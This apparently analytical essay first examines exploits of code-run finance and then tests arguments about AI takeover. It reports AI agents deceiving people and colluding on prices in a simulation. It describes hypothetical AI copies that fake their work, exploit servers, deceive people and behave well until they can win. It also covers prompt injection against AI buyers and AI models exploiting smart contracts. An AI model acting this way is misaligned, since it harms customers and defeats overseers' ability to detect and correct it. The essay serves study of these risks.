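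So even here, people could overrule the code, and they agreed that it had produced a theft. Overruling it took them nearly five weeks and split the network in two, so they could hardly do the same for every victim. Smaller reversals have followed. In November 2025, a thief took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange program, by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers, as Anthropic recounts. The smaller Gnosis blockchain then altered its ledger to recover $9 million, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

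### Mango Markets and a trap for trading bots

Mango Markets was a program for trading and borrowing cryptocurrency. It lent to anyone with enough collateral, which it valued at current market prices. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to trade with himself, so that one of them held a bet that the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, would rise. The bet covered more than 400 million tokens, so each one-cent rise added over $4 million to its value. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges from which the program took its prices. Few people traded the token, so his purchases raised its price more than tenfold in about half an hour. He borrowed about $110 million in cryptocurrency against the bet and withdrew it.

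The code ran as written, but its developers had mistakenly treated the market price as a measure of value when one buyer could move it so far. Eisenberg offered to return part of the money, and voted for his own proposal with tokens he had taken. That vote failed, but the token holders approved a second deal, under which he returned about $67 million. Mango later sued him for the remaining $47 million. Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up* reports that his lawyers replied that the token holders' vote had settled the matter.

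A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out two of the convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, and acquitted him of the third, wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that the government could still retry him on the first two. The judge based the wire fraud acquittal on the fact that Mango had no terms of service and did not require borrowers to promise repayment. He also reasoned that Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral, because the program calculated its value itself.

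The government appealed, and in a filing of 22 December 2025 it argued that "borrow" plainly implies repayment, that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest, and that people controlled the program and had paused it after the theft. The acquittal still stood in November 2026, when another judge relied on it.

The Eisenberg ruling doesn't establish that whatever code permits is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court didn't accept this defence for Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges, which it judged by their effect on the wider market.

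The later case concerned the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, whose victims ran bots that exploited other traders. The bots looked for large purchases waiting to enter Ethereum's ledger, bought the same currency first, and sold it after the large purchase had raised the price. In April 2023 the brothers placed eight purchases as bait. They also operated one of the computers that take turns adding transactions to the ledger. When its turn came, an intermediary was supposed to hide the bots' transactions until the brothers' computer had signed for them. The computer sent an invalid signature, but the intermediary failed to check it and revealed the transactions. The brothers left the bots' purchases in place and replaced their own bait with sales, so the bots paid them for currency that was now hard to resell.

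The operation took 12 seconds and made about $25 million. The network's fixed, automatic penalty for the invalid signature was about one ether, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*, or roughly $2,000 at the time. That was so small compared with the profit that it was effectively a fee for breaking the rule.

After a jury failed to agree, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) reports her reasoning that wire fraud requires a false statement that matters, and that frustrating the "spirit" of a system isn't one. She contrasted the case with spoofing, in which a fake order on a regulated exchange can deceive other traders because the exchange's rules forbid fake orders, so traders can assume that orders are genuine. Ethereum had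 no terms of use that bound the brothers.

These rulings leave judges less room to do what they did in *Gregory v. Helvering*, where they looked past a statute's words to its purpose. Those judges could do that because they had a statute to interpret, but when people replace their agreements with code without writing down a purpose, even a court that wants to help may have nothing to interpret.

### AI agents and smart contracts

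Smart contracts suit automated attackers unusually well. Anyone can read the code of many of them, copy it, and practise attacks on the copy in private. A successful attack also yields an exact sum of money, so researchers can measure an AI's ability in dollars.

In late 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested AI models on SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 smart contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Schneier quotes their summary in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*. To rule out the possibility that the models were recalling exploits from their training data, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after March 2025. CyberInsider reports that three leading models together reproduced 19 of those 34 thefts in simulation, for a simulated theft of $4.6 million.

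Cheng and colleagues ran a newer version in May 2026 with 12 contracts whose flaws became public after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. Among Anthropic's recent models, the total was doubling every 0.7 months.

That trend can't continue for long on this test, because the best model already exploits every contract in it. Dollar totals also depend on a few rich targets. In January 2026, a real thief took about $26 million from Truebit, one of the 12. CryptoRank says the original study found that losses depended far more on how much money a contract held than on how complex its code was. But the attacker's skill matters too. On one contract with a single weakness, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also drained connected pools of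 money.

These contracts were all known to be breakable, so a fairer test of whether rivals have taken the easy gains is to search contracts that nobody is known to have robbed. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* describes such a search of 2,849 recent contracts. The search found two new flaws. GPT-5 took $3,694 in simulation and cost about $3,476 to run, or about $1.30 and $1.22 per contract.

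This is very close to what Grossman and Stiglitz would have predicted, with the remaining gains just covering the cost of the search. But if the same search cost half as much, the profit would rise from $218 to about $1,956, even if the AI did not improve. The contracts' owners could also run the search, and an owner who runs it before publishing the code has the first chance to fix it.

### AI agents as shopkeepers and buyers

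Some companies have used AI agents in place of human traders, which reverses the usual comparison. An AI shopkeeper uses judgement instead of following rigid rules as a vending machine does.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in early 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers. Staff persuaded it to give out discount codes and free goods. It also offered employees 25% off, although nearly all its customers were employees, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. The business began with $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

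A second phase, reported in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, along with better tools and an AI manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The agent was still gullible. It was ready to sign a contract for the future delivery of onions at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids, until a staff member warned it. It also accepted a dubious claim that an employee had been elected the shop's chief executive.

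Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar shop more aggressively in late 2025. They persuaded it to give away almost everything, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing", and used forged documents to convince it that a board had suspended its AI manager. The shop lost more than $1,000 in a few weeks.

Neither trial gives a rate of successful manipulation. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from November 2025 in which AI customers deal with AI businesses, comes closer. Some businesses invented awards or reviews, and others hid instructions to the customer's AI in their messages, which is called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. GPT-4o, a year older, sent all its payments to the cheating businesses when they used prompt injection. Age doesn't fully explain the difference, since a small open model OpenAI released in August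 2025 did equally badly. Most models also tended to accept the first offer, which gave fast businesses a large advantage over better ones.

Newer models are harder to cheat, at least in simulation, though the same skill may also help them cheat others. Andon Labs runs a test in which an agent manages a vending business for a simulated year, starting with $500 and dealing with some suppliers who overcharge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with about $3,800, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000. Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers, promised customers refunds that it didn't pay, and agreed on prices with competitors.

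### Do formal rules make markets easier to exploit?

The cases differ in who could overrule the result, and in what those people managed to undo.

| Case | Who could overrule it | What they undid |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Exchanges and the industry regulator | Over 20,000 trades, the same day |
| Nickel, 2022 | The exchange | About $12 billion of trades, the same day |
| The DAO, 2016 | Most of the network's operators | The whole theft, after nearly five weeks |
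| Mango Markets, 2022 | Token holders, by negotiation | About $67 million of $110 million |
| Ethereum bots, 2023 | Nobody in practice | Nothing |

This fits the idea that exploits do more lasting damage where fewer people can intervene. But the table lists only a few famous cases, and the markets at the top and bottom differ in other ways besides how formal their rules are. Smart contracts are newer than stock exchanges, and small teams often write them. A stranger in any country can anonymously take the money they hold, while a stock trader needs an account in a real name. Losses from smart contracts are also public, while a bank can keep many of its losses private. A stock exchange that published its code, accepted anonymous customers and paid out instantly might have just as many thefts, however many officials it employed.

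Thefts from code-run finance do not always exploit the code. In the largest so far, in February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit required managers to approve transfers as a safeguard, but the hackers tampered with the web page they used, so the managers signed a different transaction from the one they saw.

The AI shopkeepers are more direct evidence against the idea. Nobody can talk an ordinary vending machine into giving away a PlayStation, and Anthropic's shop improved when its agent had more procedures to follow. Both facts fit Schneier's claim in his Belfer Center essay that flexible norms are easier to hack than rigid rules. Judgement protects a market only if whoever exercises it is hard to fool and can check what they are told.

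Formal rules probably make an exploit more dependable, as they do in tax law, but the attacker's chance of keeping the money depends more on whether somebody can step in before it is out of reach. The DAO's investors got their ether back because a rule in the code delayed the thief for weeks, which left time to step in.

Supervised banking depends on such delays too, and sometimes on luck. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 properly formatted requests to move $951 million out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Five requests, totaling $101 million, went through. The New York bank held up most of the others for review, partly because they included a bank branch address containing the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions.

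## Whether large-scale harm needs an exploit at all

Someone can accept the whole objection and still expect a catastrophe. A capable AI wouldn't need to exploit a flaw in the world if it could gain power the way dictators have, with money, promises and soldiers.

### Several hundred million workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI that can do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer at home, rather than a superintelligence. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it would have enough to run a huge number of copies.

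Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The same amount of computing could then run copies for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is 300 million copies working for a year, equal in number to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

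The number depends heavily on both assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, which is the central estimate in the report Karnofsky drew on, there would be 30 million copies. If training took a thousandth as much as he assumes, there would be 300,000, about as many as a very large company employs.

People could still unplug the servers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to operate. Karnofsky suggests they might get people to rent property and servers for them through payment, deception or threats. Copies inside a company might also fake their work while using its computers for their own plans. The AIs would mostly behave well until they had enough money, allies and weapons to win a fight.

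The argument has five premises:

1. An AI can do most remote work about as well as a skilled person.
2. Its owners, or the AI itself, can afford to run a vast number of copies.
3. The copies want to disempower humans and act together.
4. They can keep some of their servers safe from shutdown.
5. Their numbers and skill bring them enough money and force to defeat everyone else.

All five are empirical, but people can measure only the first two with any confidence. Karnofsky assumes the third and asks what would follow. The fourth and fifth are forecasts about a conflict that has never happened.

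He also calls civilisation "pretty robust", so his argument doesn't depend on the world being fragile. But his fourth premise involves exploits. The copies that fake their work would probably use security holes in the company's servers. If people ran very few AIs, a single AI would have to break into enough computers to start copying itself. These are software exploits, which the objector already accepts. Once the AI had its own servers, it could do much of the rest by trading, hiring and lying.

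The argument depends heavily on the third premise, because a conspiracy of 300 million copies is hard to keep secret. If one copy in a million warned a human, there would be 300 warnings. But copies of the same model might all make the same choice, in which case there could be no warnings.

### Handing over the keys

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which presents its author's views and not the institute's, argues that AI doesn't need to conspire to gain control because people will willingly put it in charge of whatever it does well. The first system dangerous enough to threaten everyone will probably also be the most useful one available, so it will already be running much of the economy.

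The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI systems. One has a team that studies every trade before approving it, while the other follows its AI without review and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI trades better than people, the second firm earns far more.

Taking control back from an AI would require agreement, which is hard to get even for something trivial. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of the lights. It would be even harder to agree to remove an AI from a hospital if the hospital saved 200 patients a week with it instead of 100.

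This argument rests on three claims about organisations: they quickly adopt the most capable AI, firms that supervise it less outcompete firms that supervise it more, and withdrawing it becomes harder with each generation. Researchers can test all three on today's systems. The essay assumes a fourth premise, that the AI will eventually have goals incompatible with human survival.

The claim about supervision is true only if carelessness rarely ruins a firm. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and the firm lost its independence soon afterwards. Suppose careless firms that survive grow by 30% a year, while careful firms grow by 10%. The careless firms as a group grow faster than the careful ones unless more than about 15% collapse each year, because 1.3 × 0.85 ≈ 1.1.

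The shutdown claim also needs a qualification. During the PHP emergency of October 2026, many governments and companies took their own websites offline within days, without waiting for others to agree. But each was mainly protecting itself, whereas a firm that switches off a profitable AI for the world's sake bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit.

Some people in the industry now discuss this danger openly. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer wrote in November 2026 that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. He thought the industry could avoid a handover, but only by changing course.

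### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor make the main opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. On their account, a loss of control takes two steps. Growing capability must first give AI systems more power, and people must then lose control of those systems.

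People who fear superintelligence tend to think AI's growing capability will inevitably turn into power, so they concentrate on giving AI good values. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capability to keep growing, but they want to stop it from turning into power. For example, operators can give an AI access only to what its task requires, audit it, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones.

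They partly agree with MIRI's example of the two firms. They write that if a person has to approve every decision, either that person ends up approving without really checking, or the firm loses business to a less careful rival. They put their trust in less burdensome controls and in regulators. Their example is self-driving cars, where Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures and Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo after losing a licence. In the arithmetic above, regulators raise the share of careless firms that fail.

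Narayanan and Kapoor also expect any handover to be slow. Electricity took about 40 years to bring large productivity gains, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

If prevention fails, they rely on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. For instance, a laboratory that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous order without knowing whether a terrorist or an AI placed it.

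Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, because much of it is secret and it raises problems of its own. The last step of Karnofsky's argument is the use of force, so their essay doesn't answer that step.

### Getting one's way with people

Adam Elkus makes a different argument against the link between intelligence and power in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis. He argues that an AI without a body has to get things done through people, who are unpredictable, self-interested and often dishonest. He complains that in most stories of an AI takeover, only humans run into difficulties.

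Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it almost alone, depended on spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear, and badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond. Elkus also points to American health officials, who had enormous expertise but couldn't persuade much of the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. People would try to swindle an AI too, and many of them would have AI tools of their own.

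Elkus accepts that none of this decisively refutes the scenarios he criticises. The examples show that intelligence and resources often fail to make people obey, but they fit Karnofsky's scenario imperfectly. Health officials needed millions of people to cooperate every day, whereas an AI could rent a warehouse with the help of one person. An AI could also use copies of itself as analysts, which would have no careers to protect by flattering their leader. But the copies would tend to share its mistakes, so they might all make the same error, such as expecting the Ukrainians to surrender.

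Friction can defeat a plan without preventing enormous harm. Putin failed to take Kyiv, but the war in Ukraine has killed hundreds of thousands of people.

### The critics' answers

The best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is Scott Alexander's, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within about a decade. Alexander argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, so the caution of hospitals reveals little about that speed. He considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

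Alexander also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered such figures in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, by citing a medical association's survey. It counted transcribing notes as "using AI", and only 12% of the doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. MIRI's argument depends on how often doctors let the AI decide, which neither figure shows.

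Alexander illustrates the limits of control with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens: a good password will stop ordinary criminals, but nothing will stop Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore also worry about their own staff's loyalty. Alexander thinks access rules and monitoring are useful against AI systems of roughly human ability but will fail against much more capable ones.

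Kraus (2025) is less sure. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* reviews a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, tell the story of an AI that escapes, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus notes that people could make each step harder, for instance with better security at AI companies and biology laboratories. By then there might also be billions of other AI agents, some of which might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another because humans won't know how to control them. Kraus replies that moderate success at aligning AI may be enough to prevent such a widespread conspiracy.

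In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted that AI would change jobs slowly but did not accept that its dangers were normal. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether new capabilities help attackers or defenders more.

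They think defenders can win, because programmers have long used automatic bug-finding tools to protect software that criminals could attack with the same tools. But they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real danger, and call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming". This is a serious concession, since their plan relies on governments and thousands of organisations doing work they have mostly put off.

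Narayanan gives newer evidence about the handover in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, where he told Mounk that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. People still decide what to build, check the result and answer for it. Mounk wondered whether companies designed around AI from the start could replace more of that human judgement. People can also answer for something without controlling it. A manager who approves code that nobody has read is accountable for it, even though the AI made most of the choices.

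### Slow, visible and contested

Here the objector has dropped the claim that there is nothing to exploit and argues only that every route to power is slow, visible and contested, so people will have time to notice and stop an AI that takes one.

How much time people have to respond depends on how fast the AI's resources grow. Suppose its money grows from $1 million to $1 trillion, which takes 20 doublings. After 13 doublings it has about $8 billion, which might be enough to attract attention. People then have seven years to respond if the money doubles every year, or seven months if it doubles every month. Rapid growth would be hard to sustain, because large trades move prices and factories take time to build. It would also be hard to hide, although an AI could divide its money among hundreds of companies with human owners.

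In the terms of the step model, Karnofsky's AIs have to keep the chance of detection low for a long time while rivals and regulators look for them. The objection is fairly persuasive against that plan, but less so against MIRI's route. That route can be slow and completely visible without anyone contesting it, because each new use of AI makes money or saves lives and each system is doing what its owner asked.

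### What would tell the two sides apart

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of November 2025, the two camps agreed that the "normal technology" view would have failed if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI rapidly improving itself.

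These tests mostly measure capability, and capability is a poor guide to power. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by the time it finishes training. Common Dreams reported that a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof in November 2026 that was found with the company's model Claude, but a proof alone gives an AI no control over anything.

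Observations about control would be more useful. Both camps agree that current AIs should not run critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making. MIRI's argument becomes weaker if organisations keep to that rule when breaking it would be profitable, and stronger if they break it or keep using a system after a serious warning because they can't work without it. A hospital or bank could find out how much it depends on its AI by switching it off for a day.

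Karnofsky's fourth premise can be tested more directly. With permission and a strict spending limit, researchers could have AI agents try to secretly earn money and rent servers. Investigators who didn't know which accounts were involved would try to find them. This would at least show how easy the early stages are to detect.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also predicted that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute projects that AI will match the best human forecasters around mid-2027, so the forecasting prediction may soon be tested. The persuasion prediction is harder to check, because most experiments measure changes of opinion that require no sacrifice from the participants.

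Good behaviour is the hardest evidence to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to earn trust through its record on smaller tasks, but the AIs Karnofsky describes would behave well on purpose until they could win. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a system is deceiving you, and it passes 50 independent tests that an honest system would always pass. Your estimate should fall to under 1% if each test has a 5% chance of exposing a deceptive system, but stay at 10% if the tests can't expose one. Researchers can estimate how good the tests are by training some models to deceive and counting how many the testers catch, although a more capable system might hide its deception better than those models.
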